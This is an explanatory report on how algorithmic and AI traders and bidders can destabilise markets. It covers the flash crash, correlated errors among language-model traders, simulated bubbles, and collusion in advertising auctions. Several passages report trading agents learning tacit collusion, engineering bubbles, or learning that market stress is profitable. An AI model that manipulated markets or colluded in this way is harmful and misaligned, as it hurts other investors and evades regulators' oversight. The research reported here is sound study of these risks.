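| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had bought some of these contracts, sell about 2,000, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
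| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to recover |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High trading volume usually means many buyers, but here much of it came from high-frequency traders passing the same contracts back and forth. If other investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders also trade 20,000 contracts among themselves, the program sells 2,700, even though there are no new buyers.

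The fall spread to shares because some firms bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. Many market makers' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far. Some orders then matched placeholder offers that market makers had never expected anyone to accept, and a few shares sold for a penny. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

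These algorithms followed rules that people had written and were not learning AI. The high-frequency traders' rules don't seem to have malfunctioned. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun, 2017) examined records of E-mini trades from that day and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These traders normally hold few contracts and get rid of them quickly, so they were poorly placed to absorb a sale of 75,000.

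How much the fund's order mattered is still disputed. The exchange's owner, CME, objected that the order made up less than 9% of trading while it was running. But high-frequency traders' purchases and sales largely cancelled out, so the fund accounted for a much larger share of the net selling. US authorities later said that a British trader, Navinder Sarao, had contributed to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. In 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing, the legal term for placing such orders.

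*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So et al., 2026) describes the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules acting together. This doesn't fit the official account very well, in which the fund's program and the high-frequency traders followed different rules and each made the other's effect worse. Algorithms with similar rules could cause a crash more directly, by all selling at once.

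### When many traders make the same mistake

Suppose 100 traders each misjudge an asset's value, typically by $1. If their errors are independent, most of them cancel out, and the average is typically off by only 10 cents. If the traders use similar models or read the same news, their errors are correlated. With N traders, a typical individual error of σ and a correlation of ρ between any two traders' errors, the variance of the average error is

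(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 traders is typically off by 71 cents, and so is the average of a million.

Ross and colleagues tested how similarly seven language models trade by giving them 64 scenarios. They removed the part of each model's orders that depended on the gap between the asset's price and its value, then compared the rest. The more capable two models were on general tests, the more similar the rest of their orders were. Models from the same company were not noticeably more alike than models from different companies. Averaging the orders of such models would still leave about half the variance of a single model, no matter how many were included.

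This may overstate how much capability makes models' reasoning more similar. Weaker models often give erratic answers, which lowers their correlation with other models. The remaining decisions also include reactions that sensible traders might well share, such as those to analysts' opinions.

Similarity among traders is harmless, or even useful, when they are right about an asset's value. Ross and colleagues simulated a market in which an asset's value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As language-model agents replaced noise traders, prices followed these changes more closely. With only language-model agents, the average pricing error was between $1.33 and $2.10, depending on the model.

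The researchers then showed every agent eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. If an agent believes that a displayed value of $120 is 25% too high, it thinks the asset is worth $96 and sells at $100 when it should buy. The average error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only noise traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

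The shared mistake was largely built into this test, because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate and no one in the market read anything else. A real market would probably include some traders who ignored the comments and bought. The ranking of the three models fits the idea that better models can make markets riskier, but it is based on three runs per condition.

### Why risk could grow faster than adoption

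If similar traders also react to the price moves they cause, the danger can grow faster than the number of firms that use AI. An April 2026 draft of what became Meng and Chen's *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement* (2026) contained a model of this. Its main quantity, r, measures how much of a price move comes back as a further move because of how AI traders react:

r = φ × ρ × β ÷ D

Here φ is the share of traders who use AI, and ρ is how closely their signals agree. The feedback strength β is how much their predictions change the prices they predict. D is the market's depth, or how much trading it takes to move the price. As in the selling loop above, a shock grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − r).

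Suppose ρ × β ÷ D is 0.8. A 1% shock becomes 1.25% if a quarter of traders use AI, 1.67% if half do, 2.5% if three quarters do, and 5% if all of them do. The last quarter of traders to adopt AI adds ten times as much as the first. The increase is even steeper if depth shrinks as AI spreads.

The November version that replaced this draft puts its theory in an appendix and calls it uncalibrated, meaning that nobody has estimated its terms from real markets. It looks for signs of similarity in US filings instead. Meng and Chen compared funds whose advisers say they use AI in investment decisions with funds whose advisers don't mention it. During the market stress of March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, funds' sales overlapped 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points more in the AI group than in the other group, but each difference could be due to chance. The AI group's returns moved together slightly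 less than the other group's, which could also be due to chance.

These results can't settle the question, because an adviser that doesn't mention AI may still use it, and the filings don't show which models the others use or when they adopted them. The sorting of advisers was also unreliable, since a second language model applying the same rule agreed only weakly with the first. Meng and Chen conclude that regulators would need records of which model a firm used, for which decisions, and when people overruled it.

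AI wealth managers that give similar advice could also lead many private investors to sell at the same time. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) examines this risk and ways to prevent it.

### Speculators that plan a bubble

The Q-learning speculators in the previous section earned more by trading less on their information. Speculators that can plan may instead trade too much. The model in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026) includes a few speculators that can anticipate how today's trades will change the market they face later. It also includes momentum traders, who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs, who have a limited ability to trade against mispricing.

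A simplified example shows how the speculators make money. Suppose a share is worth $100, and each share bought raises the price by 1 cent.

1. Two speculators buy 100 shares each. The price rises to $102, and they pay $101 on average.
2. Momentum traders see the rise and buy 300 shares, while arbitrageurs sell 100. The price reaches $104.
3. The speculators sell all 200 shares. The price falls to $102, and they receive $103 on average, for a total profit of $400.

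The momentum traders have paid about $103 for shares worth $100. If the arbitrageurs could have sold 300 shares instead of 100, the price would have stayed at $102 and the speculators would have made nothing. The scheme therefore works only if the momentum traders react strongly and the arbitrageurs can't fully offset them.

The plan also depends on the speculators trusting each other. At the peak, a speculator who sells first gets $103.50 a share on average and the other gets $102.50, so both are tempted to sell early. This is called time inconsistency, because a plan that suited everyone at the start no longer suits them once the bubble is large. Punishing a speculator who breaks the plan is also difficult if no large bubble forms.

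In the simulations, the speculators still learned to coordinate without communicating. They used a more complex form of the price-trigger strategy, in which a large enough price move sets off aggressive trading. When momentum trading was strong, they learned to create bubbles after good news and then sell together. They could also do the reverse, pushing prices too low and then buying.

Goldstein (2026) argues in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* that such experiments carry over to real markets better than experiments with people, because the programs can't detect whether they are in a laboratory. This seems too confident. A simulated market can differ from a real one even if the programs can't detect the difference, and the pricing programs that Calvano and colleagues trained did badly at first against rivals they hadn't trained against. Real momentum traders might also change their strategy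 after losing money often enough.

### Do language-model traders create bubbles?

Some studies find that markets of language-model traders produce bubbles much like those of human traders, while others find that prices stay close to the asset's value. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) found both outcomes when they tested 15 models in the same market, which they copied from a 2008 experiment with people.

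Six agents forecast the price of an asset for 50 periods. They don't trade. The price depends on the average of their forecasts:

price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The asset pays an average dividend of 3 and cash earns 5% interest, so the asset is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. Its price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, but about 98 if everyone forecasts 100. High forecasts therefore raise the price almost to the forecast level, and an agent that expects prices to keep rising can help cause the rise.

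Five of the models produced bubbles, defined in the study as a price above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods. Four of these models did so in every run. Human traders produced bubbles in five of six markets. Three models, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near the asset's value of 60. With the other seven, prices drifted or fluctuated without becoming a bubble.

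Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come mostly from moderately capable models, which can project a trend but can't work out the asset's value. In support of this, Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers turned off its reasoning. But o3, a much stronger model, produced a bubble in every run, so ability can't be the whole explanation. Both o3 and Gemini 3 Flash also recognised the original experiment, an advantage that human players lack. This also weakens Goldstein's argument when the traders are language models.

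*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) used a different market, in which 20 agents held cash and shares and traded for 20 periods. On average across 14 models, the price rose above the share's value of 14 and then fell back, as it often does in experiments with people. The agents expected recent price rises to continue. When the price had just risen by 10%, they raised their forecast of the return ten periods ahead by about 6 percentage points.

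But the models behind this average differed widely. With DeepSeek V3, prices almost always stayed at 14. With GPT-4o Mini, they were typically off by about 10, and with Llama 3.1 70B by slightly more. The error almost disappeared with the newer Llama 3.3 70B, so even two versions of the same model can behave very differently.

The two studies seem to disagree partly because they differ on how large an error has to be to count as a bubble. GPT-4o Mini appears in both. Saxena and colleagues list it among the models that don't produce bubbles, although its prices peaked at an average of 58% above the asset's value. In Ouyang and Sui's market, its typical error was about 74% of the value.

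The experiment's design may also contribute to the bubbles. Ouyang and Sui's agents earn 5% interest per period on their cash, so they have more and more money to bid for a fixed number of shares. An agent that starts with 100 and leaves it alone has about 265 after 20 periods. Prompts that discouraged particular biases made bubbles much smaller, and prompts that encouraged those biases made bubbles larger. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require prompts that discourage the biases, since a firm that profits from bubbles would have little reason to use them voluntarily.

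Real markets will contain a mixture of models. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, a bubble formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models produced bubbles on their own. In some runs, prices were calm for 25 periods before a bubble began.

Models that normally forecast 60, the asset's actual worth, stopped doing so when the other agents followed trends. An agent in this market earns nothing if its forecast is off by more than 7, so a forecast of 60 is useless when the price is 300. In a market with five Qwen3-14B agents, Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast. It earned 536 per period, compared with their 388, and bubbles rose and burst faster than in a market with only Qwen agents. GPT-5 Mini was more cautious and slowed the bubbles, but earned only 320.

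Adding a better-informed or more capable trader therefore doesn't guarantee a more stable market. Ouyang and Sui's results from mixed markets also suggest this. Several of these markets had errors between those of the two models they combined, but some were about as bad as the worse model. The models in both studies are weaker than the best available in late 2026, and neither study shows how the stronger models would behave.

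### What central banks and regulators say

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's largest economies, warned in a November 2024 report, cited by Meng and Chen, that reliance on the same AI providers and more closely correlated markets could cause instability. Staff at the European Central Bank (ECB) had raised similar concerns in May 2024.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that firms might take similar positions, and that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Dou, Goldstein and Ji's simulated speculators behave similarly to such a model, although they profit from price swings rather than from a wider crisis.

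Goldstein presented that work at the ECB's 2026 forum in Sintra, Portugal, and told regulators that they may have to stop relying on evidence of communication or intent, since the programs coordinated without either. The views in the paper are Goldstein's own, not ECB policy.

Danielsson (2024) is more concerned with speed, and models a crisis as a situation in which each firm has more reason to sell or withdraw money the more others do so. In this model, AI lets firms recognise such a situation sooner and act on it faster, which makes crises quicker and more severe. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) offers some experimental support. In its simulations of bank runs and similar situations, language-model agents often destabilised the system without being told to.

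Danielsson proposes that authorities build their own AI, connect it directly to firms' AI, and set up facilities that automatically provide support in a crisis. An automatic response could be fast enough to help, but speculators might learn what triggers it and trade in anticipation.

### Trading halts and kill switches

A trading halt pauses all trading so that people can check what has happened and new buyers can arrive. In the United States, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, unless it is late in the day. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. A separate rule covers individual shares. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the last five minutes, and if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

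During the flash crash, the five-second pause in E-mini trading was long enough for buyers to return. But the halt for the whole stock market never took effect, because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and the lowest threshold was then a 10% fall.

Halts can cause problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected funds that trade like shares. Some of the shares these funds held were also paused, so traders struggled to work out what the funds were worth. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. As prices approached these limits, investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell quickly. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule that evening.

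The slower problems described above might not trigger a halt. The speculators in the earlier example moved the price by only 4%, and a bubble that grows over several weeks may never come near a daily limit. When traders sell because they have all read the same false report, a pause helps only if someone corrects the report before trading resumes.

A kill switch stops only one firm's software from sending orders and usually cancels those still waiting. It is most useful when a program is clearly broken. In August 2012, faulty software at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. An automatic switch could have limited the damage, but Knight would still have held the shares it had already bought.

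In a feedback loop, there may be no broken program to switch off. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders behaved during the flash crash much as they had on the days before, so a firm checking its own software would have seen little wrong. If many market makers switch off their programs at once, sellers have fewer buyers, as happened in the stock market that afternoon.

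## Learning algorithms in advertising auctions

The competing agents in an advertising auction are buyers, so low bids benefit them and reduce the seller's revenue. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, calls the seller's revenue shortfall "bid suppression", whatever its cause. Even simple learning programs can suppress bids, but the effect depends heavily on the payment rule and on what information the programs receive after each auction.

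### Why first-price auctions are vulnerable

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learners bid for an ad slot that was worth 1 to both of them. Bids could range from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Each learner kept one running estimate for each of the 19 possible bids and had no other memory of earlier auctions. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each.

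In a single auction, competing bidders would both bid 0.95 under either payment rule. The programs learned to bid this amount in second-price auctions, and the seller earned 0.95. In first-price auctions the seller earned only 0.24 on average, though outcomes varied widely. The two bidders' combined profit was 0.76 per auction, compared with 0.05 under competition and 0.95 in a perfect cartel, which gives a profit index of about 0.79.

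The two formats differ in how a program profits from outbidding its rival. Suppose both have been bidding 0.30. Ties are random, so each wins half of the auctions. This is what one of them would earn per auction if its rival stayed at 0.30:

| Own bid | First-price auction | Second-price auction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
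| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In the first-price auction, the best bid is exactly one step above the rival's. A typical cycle then looks like this:

1. Program A tries 0.35, earns 0.65 and keeps bidding it.
2. Program B now loses every auction at 0.30. Its estimate for that bid falls, and it tries others until it also bids 0.35.
3. Each program wins half of the auctions again, but earns only 0.325. Their estimates for 0.35 fall.
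4. A's estimate for 0.30 still dates from when both programs bid 0.30, so A tries that bid again. If B does the same at about the same time, both are back where they started.

In the second-price auction, a program that bids 0.80 against a rival's 0.30 pays only 0.30, so it gains nothing by lowering its bid. The rival can win only by bidding at least 0.80. Their next tie therefore tends to be at a higher bid, and over time their bids climb to 0.95.

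Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested whether competitive bidding is easier to learn in a second-price auction because bidding the slot's full value is always a best choice there. When the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, the programs became competitive more often as the weight on the losing bid rose, even though no bid is always best under such a rule. Restricting exploration to neighbouring bids changed little, so a failure to find profitable higher bids did not explain why the programs stayed at low ones. When the programs started at bids of 0.40, they returned to competitive bids in the second-price auction but not in the first-price one.

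The paper calls the low bids tacit collusion. But programs without memory can't punish a rival, so the result fits only the broad definition of algorithmic collusion. The low bidding resembles the cycles between high and low prices that Banchio and Mantegazza found in sellers without memory.

Adding a third bidder helped the seller somewhat by making low bids harder to sustain, but low bids returned when the programs gave the future even more weight. A minimum price of 0.20 ruled out the lowest bids but otherwise changed the pattern little.

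### Telling bidders what would have won

When Google's ad exchange switched to first-price auctions, Google also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won each auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz's programs used this information to calculate what each of the 19 possible bids would have earned, and updated all their estimates at once. In 500 simulations, bids rose almost to the competitive level.

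The feedback breaks the cycle at step 4. Once A has moved to 0.35, the feedback shows that 0.30 would earn nothing, so neither program returns to it. When they tie at 0.35, it also shows that 0.40 would have earned 0.60 instead of 0.325. The programs keep outbidding each other until they reach 0.90, where bidding one step higher no longer earns more. The same kind of calculation brought prices down in Asker and colleagues' experiments.

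However, feedback doesn't guarantee competition. Banchio and Skrzypacz point out that programs with memory could use feedback to notice when a rival has outbid them and punish that rival. In Fish and colleagues' auction experiment, the GPT-4 bidders that kept 23% of the item's value also saw the lowest winning bid after every round.

In search advertising, better information can even reduce the seller's revenue. Search engines usually sell several slots at once in a generalised second-price auction. The highest bidder gets the top slot, the next highest gets the second, and each pays the next bid below its own for every click. Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising*, give an example with five advertisers who value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots that attract 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. In the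 equilibrium that they use as a benchmark, the four lower bids are 3.15, 2.30, 1.60 and 1, so the search engine earns

20 × 3.15 + 10 × 2.30 + 5 × 1.60 + 2 × 1 = 96

In their simulations, well-informed programs mostly bid below this benchmark. Giving Q-learners more accurate starting estimates lowered the search engine's revenue. Revenue was also usually lower when the bidders were neural networks that knew the auction's rules and could calculate what other bids would have earned. Advertisers gained, and the slots more often went to those who valued them most. Revenue also fell when several advertisers bid through the same agency, which could coordinate their bids.

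In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, the same researchers found that giving Q-learners less detailed data on rivals' bids raised the seller's revenue substantially and persistently. This gives a search engine a reason to share less data. *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets*, a later paper by Decarolis and others, also concludes that platforms can use their superior information to raise revenue.

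These results seem to contradict Banchio and Skrzypacz's, but the simulated auctions differ. Decarolis and colleagues' programs have memory, value clicks differently and compete for several slots. The generalised second-price auction also has many equilibria, so well-informed programs may be finding one that suits advertisers better. That may not fully explain the results, because the programs also bid too little under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment rule, where bidding one's true value is always a best choice. The effect of feedback in one kind of auction therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect in another.

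### Other algorithms and other starting points

The low bids in first-price auctions also depend on the programs' initial estimates for each bid. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) reproduced Banchio and Skrzypacz's result and then varied the settings. The original programs started with very high estimates for every bid, as Asker and colleagues' pricing programs did. With a constant rate of exploration, programs that started with high estimates kept returning to low bids, while those that started with estimates of zero learned to bid competitively. Giving the future less weight also raised bids.

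Bidding was also more competitive when the two bidders used different algorithms. A Q-learner reached competitive bids when it faced Exp3, an algorithm that picks bids at random but favours those that have done well. Most other pairings of common algorithms also led to competitive bids, though a few Q-learners still bid below the competitive level against certain rivals.

Exp3 belongs to a family of algorithms that minimise regret, the difference between what a program earned and what it would have earned by always making the best single bid. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) shows that minimising regret isn't enough to prevent collusion, by constructing two regret-minimising programs that sustain arbitrarily high prices in a simple pricing market. But many common algorithms, including Exp3, also learn to avoid actions whose average past result is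 clearly worse than another's. Nisan and Zerah prove that programs that do this end up close to the competitive price in a market like Calvano and colleagues'.

That proof relies on ruling out prices that are worse than some other price whatever the rival does. This method is of little use for first-price auctions, where hardly any bid is worse than another in every case, because most bids earn nothing when a rival bids very high. Bichler and colleagues cite a separate proof by Deng and colleagues that such algorithms reach equilibrium in first-price auctions if at least two bidders share the highest value.

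### Misleading one's own agent

An advertiser also has to tell its bidding agent what an ad slot is worth. In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2022), Kolumbus and Nisan found that advertisers can gain by misreporting this value to their own agent in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price auction. The usual advice to people who bid for themselves is the reverse, that they should bid their true value only in a second-price auction.

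This happens because a losing agent learns little about which losing bid is best. Suppose a slot is worth 60 cents to shop A and 50 cents to shop B, and both shops give their agents these true values. A's agent learns to win. B's agent then earns nothing whatever it bids, so its bids stay spread out below 50 cents. If they average 35 cents, A pays 35 cents on average, and the seller earns 15 cents less than it would if both agents bid truthfully.

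Now suppose B tells its agent that the slot is worth 80 cents. B's agent learns to win, and this time it is A's agent whose bids stay spread out, below 60 cents. If those bids average 42 cents, B makes 8 cents per auction by exaggerating. If A had always bid its full 60 cents, B would have lost 10 cents each time.

In a first-price auction, the winning agent learns to bid just above the most its rival will bid, which is roughly the value that the rival reported. If B exaggerated its value, its agent would learn to pay about 60 cents for a slot worth 50. B therefore does best to report its true value.

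### Which settings matter most

Most of these studies change only one or two settings at a time. Rawat varied many at once, using Q-learners, contextual bandits (more sophisticated learning algorithms), and software that spreads a budget over many auctions.

The number of bidders affected revenue far more than the learning software's settings, such as its learning rate or how much it explored. The difference in revenue between few and many bidders was about 11% of average revenue for Q-learners with constant values, and about 29% for one of the bandit algorithms. The payment rule made almost no difference on average for the Q-learners. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used bandit algorithms, and first-price auctions earned more when the software managed a budget, which is a different problem from learning what a bid is worth.

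Rawat's average effect of close to zero is compatible with Banchio and Skrzypacz's result. Rawat averages over many combinations of settings, including some in which the programs update all their estimates at once, and first-price auctions could still do badly in the combination that Banchio and Skrzypacz chose.

The first version of Rawat's study, *Algorithmic Collusion in Auctions*, found that first-price auctions reduced revenue by 0.09 on average for a slot worth 1. The loss was 0.12 when Q-learners updated one estimate at a time and 0.07 when they updated all of them. It seemed slightly larger when the programs gave the future more weight, though this could be due to chance. The learning rate made no clear difference. The redesigned study no longer finds an overall loss for such bidders, so the effect of update timing is more believable than the size of the loss.

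### Advertisers who want the best return

A first-price auction can also earn less without collusion or failure to learn. The 2026 version of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, published in *Information Systems Research*, assumes that bidders maximise their return on investment, which is profit divided by the price paid. Advertisers often hand a fixed budget to a bidding company and don't expect any of it back, so they judge the company by how much each dollar achieves.

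If an ad slot is worth 80 cents, cutting the price from 60 to 40 cents doubles the profit, from 20 to 40 cents, but triples the return, from 33% to 100%. A bidder that optimizes for return will therefore accept a lower chance of winning to get a lower price. In a second-price auction its bid doesn't affect the price, so it still bids the full 80 cents.

The paper derives equilibrium bids for bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a minimum price of 0.05, its formulas give these results:

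| | Two bidders | Five bidders |
|---|---|---|
| First-price bid for a slot worth 0.80, maximising profit | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| First-price bid for a slot worth 0.80, maximising return | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Average revenue, second-price auction | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Average revenue, first-price auction, maximising return | 0.18 | 0.63 |

If all bidders maximised profit, both formats would earn the same on average. When they maximise return, the first-price auction earns 45% less with two bidders, but only 6% less with five.

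The researchers then checked whether programs would learn these bids by simulating three return-maximising bidders over ten million auctions, using Exp3 and two other common algorithms. Bids and revenue moved close to the calculated equilibrium, whether the bidders used the same algorithm or different ones. The programs did not systematically bid below the equilibrium.

The 2024 version of the study called collusion "an exception and not the rule". The more cautious published version states that it provides no evidence that collusion is unlikely in real ad markets. The simulations leave out changes in demand and competition, as well as the management of budgets over time. The simulated programs work with the actual value of each ad slot, but real bidding software has to estimate this value from incomplete data, since there is no record of whether a reader would have clicked on an ad that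 lost the auction. Companies' own algorithms may also behave differently, and nobody outside these companies can observe their exact goals.

The study also differs from Banchio and Skrzypacz's experiment in that the value of a slot changes from auction to auction, so a program's rival doesn't keep making the same bid. This probably makes it harder for two programs to settle on a low bid together. The study therefore offers a plausible second explanation for low revenue but doesn't rule out the first.

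### What revenue after the change of format can show

The move from second-price to first-price auctions may offer a test of these theories if we compare the prices bidders paid before and after it. A fall in bids alone is not evidence either way, because sensible bidders bid less in first-price auctions.

Goke, Weintraub, Mastromonaco and Seljan (2021) made this comparison using publishers that switched at different times. Prices rose by 35% to 75% immediately after the change, compared with publishers that had not yet switched. In later switches, the increase faded over time. Many bidders probably kept bidding at first as if they would pay only the second-highest bid, and then learned to bid less. A fall in revenue after the first few months may therefore be the end of a temporary gain.

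According to *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, some exchanges reported significantly lower revenue after switching, and the trade publication AdExchanger linked a $5 million loss at the exchange PubMatic to the change. But advertising budgets also change with the economy and the season, and advertisers may have moved spending between exchanges that switched at different times.

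Even a reliable estimate of lost revenue wouldn't show what caused the loss. Researchers can see bids but usually not what a slot was worth to each bidder, and a low bid may come from collusion, a high target return or a low value. Comparing auctions with few and many bidders wouldn't identify the cause either, because both main explanations predict smaller losses when more bidders take part.

Changing the feedback that bidders receive could be a better test of why programs bid low. Telling them the lowest bid that would have won should raise revenue if their estimates are out of date, but should make little difference in the long run if they have learned that bidding low maximises their return. Google's switch to first-price auctions can't separate the two explanations, because Google introduced the feedback at the same time. An exchange could separate them by keeping its auction format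 and giving the feedback in only some of its auctions.

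## Automated bidding under budgets and return targets

An advertiser using an autobidder might ask for as many sales as possible on a daily budget of $500, with at least $4 in sales for every dollar spent, and let the software set each bid. By late 2026 this was the prevalent way to manage ad campaigns, according to *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026). Unlike the return-maximising bidders described earlier, these advertisers only need their return to stay above a minimum, and the software buys as much as it can within that limit.

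### One multiplier for every slot

Aggarwal and colleagues set out the autobidder's problem. Let v be the value of the sales that a slot should bring, p its price, B the budget and τ the return target. The software chooses slots to

maximise total v

subject to total p ≤ B and total p ≤ total v ÷ τ

With a target of 4, the software can spend at most a quarter of the value it wins. Suppose a shop has this target and plenty of budget, and four slots come up in second-price auctions:

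| Slot | Expected sales | Spending the target allows | Price (best rival bid) | Price ÷ allowed spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3.20 | $0.80 | $0.30 | 0.38 |
| B | $1.60 | $0.40 | $0.30 | 0.75 |
| C | $2.40 | $0.60 | $0.75 | 1.25 |
| D | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 2.00 |

If the software bids the allowed amount for each slot, it wins A and B for $0.60, although the target allows $1.20. It can use the spare 60 cents to help buy C, which brings its spending to $1.35 out of an allowed $1.80. Buying D too would bring the total to $2.35, which is 5 cents too much.

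The software can win exactly A, B and C by bidding 1.5 times the allowed amount for every slot. These bids win the slots whose ratio in the last column is below 1.5, which bring the most sales per dollar. A plan that bought a slot with a higher ratio than one it skipped could get more sales for the same money by swapping them. The higher bids don't make A and B more expensive, because in a second-price auction the price depends only on rivals' bids. A single multiplier is exactly right only if each slot is a tiny part of the total, but a campaign that buys thousands of slots comes close to that. A tight budget requires a lower multiplier, and if both the budget and the return target matter, the software uses the lower of the two multipliers.

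A bidder can meet its target without making the most profit. If the shop keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales, it loses 15 cents on slot C, but the cheap slots keep the average return on target. A profit-maximising bidder would have stopped at B. *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues, 2024) suggests that advertisers accept this because they can check whether a target was met. They can see what they spent and sold, but to check that the software had made as much profit as possible, they would need to know what other bids would have won.

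### Adjusting the multiplier during the day

The software doesn't know the day's prices in advance, so it corrects the multiplier as it goes. It raises the multiplier when spending is below what the target allows and lowers it when spending is too high, making bigger corrections for bigger gaps. For a daily budget of $480, the software might plan to spend $10 in each half-hour and lower its bids after a half-hour that cost $14. Many systems also consider how the gap has built up over time and how fast it is changing.

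Simple rules of this kind can work very well for a single bidder. Aggarwal and colleagues describe one by Balseiro and Gur for a profit-maximising bidder with a budget. If values and prices keep following the same pattern, the profit the bidder misses compared with perfect foresight grows only with the square root of the number of auctions. With 100 times as many auctions, the total loss is about 10 times as large, so the loss per auction falls to about a tenth. But this condition fails when the prices come from other autobidders that are also adjusting their bids.

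### How half the value can disappear

Even if all the autobidders have settled on the right multipliers, the slots can go to the wrong advertisers. Suppose the return target is 1, so each bidder can spend up to the total value of the slots it wins. Bidder 1 values slot A at $1 and slot B at 1 cent. Bidder 2 values only slot B, at $1. The best outcome gives A to bidder 1 and B to bidder 2, for a total value of $2.

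Nobody else bids for A, so bidder 1 gets it for free and has $1 to spend on B, the only other slot. With a multiplier of 102, it bids $1.02 for B, beats bidder 2's bid of $1 and pays $1. It has now spent $1 on slots worth $1.01, which meets its target. Bidder 2 would have to pay $1.02 to win back a slot worth $1, which would break its target. Neither bidder can do better by changing its bids, so this is an equilibrium, with a total value of only $1.01.

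The price of anarchy measures how bad such outcomes can get. It is the largest ratio, across all possible markets, of the best possible total value to the total value in the worst equilibrium. Total value means what advertisers are willing to pay for the slots they get, given their targets and budgets. In the example, the ratio is 2 ÷ 1.01, or about 1.98, and it approaches 2 as bidder 1's value for B approaches zero.

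In second-price auctions, the best possible allocation is worth at most twice as much as the allocation in any equilibrium. Mehta (2022) sketches the proof in *Auction Design in an Auto-bidding Setting*, and Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta had published it in 2019. Value is lost only on slots that go to the wrong bidder. The winner of such a slot pays at least what the right bidder bid, which is at least what the slot is worth to the right bidder. The total value of these slots to the right bidders is therefore no more than what the winners spent on them. The winners' targets stop them from spending more than the value they received, so the value lost can't exceed the value obtained.

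The example depends on an extreme multiplier, so a limit on multipliers would make it less severe. If no multiplier could exceed 10, bidder 1 could win B only if it valued B at more than 10 cents, and the total value would be at least $1.10.

### Auction format, minimum prices and randomness

The guarantee depends on the auction's rules and on how freely the software can bid:

| Auction | Price of anarchy | Guaranteed share of the best possible value |
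|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 2 | 50% |
| First-price, any bids | 2 | 50% |
| First-price, one multiplier per bidder | 1 | 100% |
| Second-price with some randomness, two bidders | at most 1.90 | 53% |
| First-price with some randomness, two bidders | at most 1.80 | 56% |
| Second-price, minimum prices of at least 80% of value | at most 1.20 | 83% |

First-price auctions look ideal if each bidder has to use one multiplier. With a return target of 1, a multiplier above 1 would mean overpaying for every slot, so all bidders use 1 and each slot goes to whoever values it most. But Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022), in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*, point out that software can do better by bidding low where there is little competition and high elsewhere. Bidder 1 could then offer almost nothing for A and just over $1 for B, which brings back the bad outcome. (These results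 also assume that the software doesn't learn to keep its bids low, as some Q-learners do in first-price auctions.)

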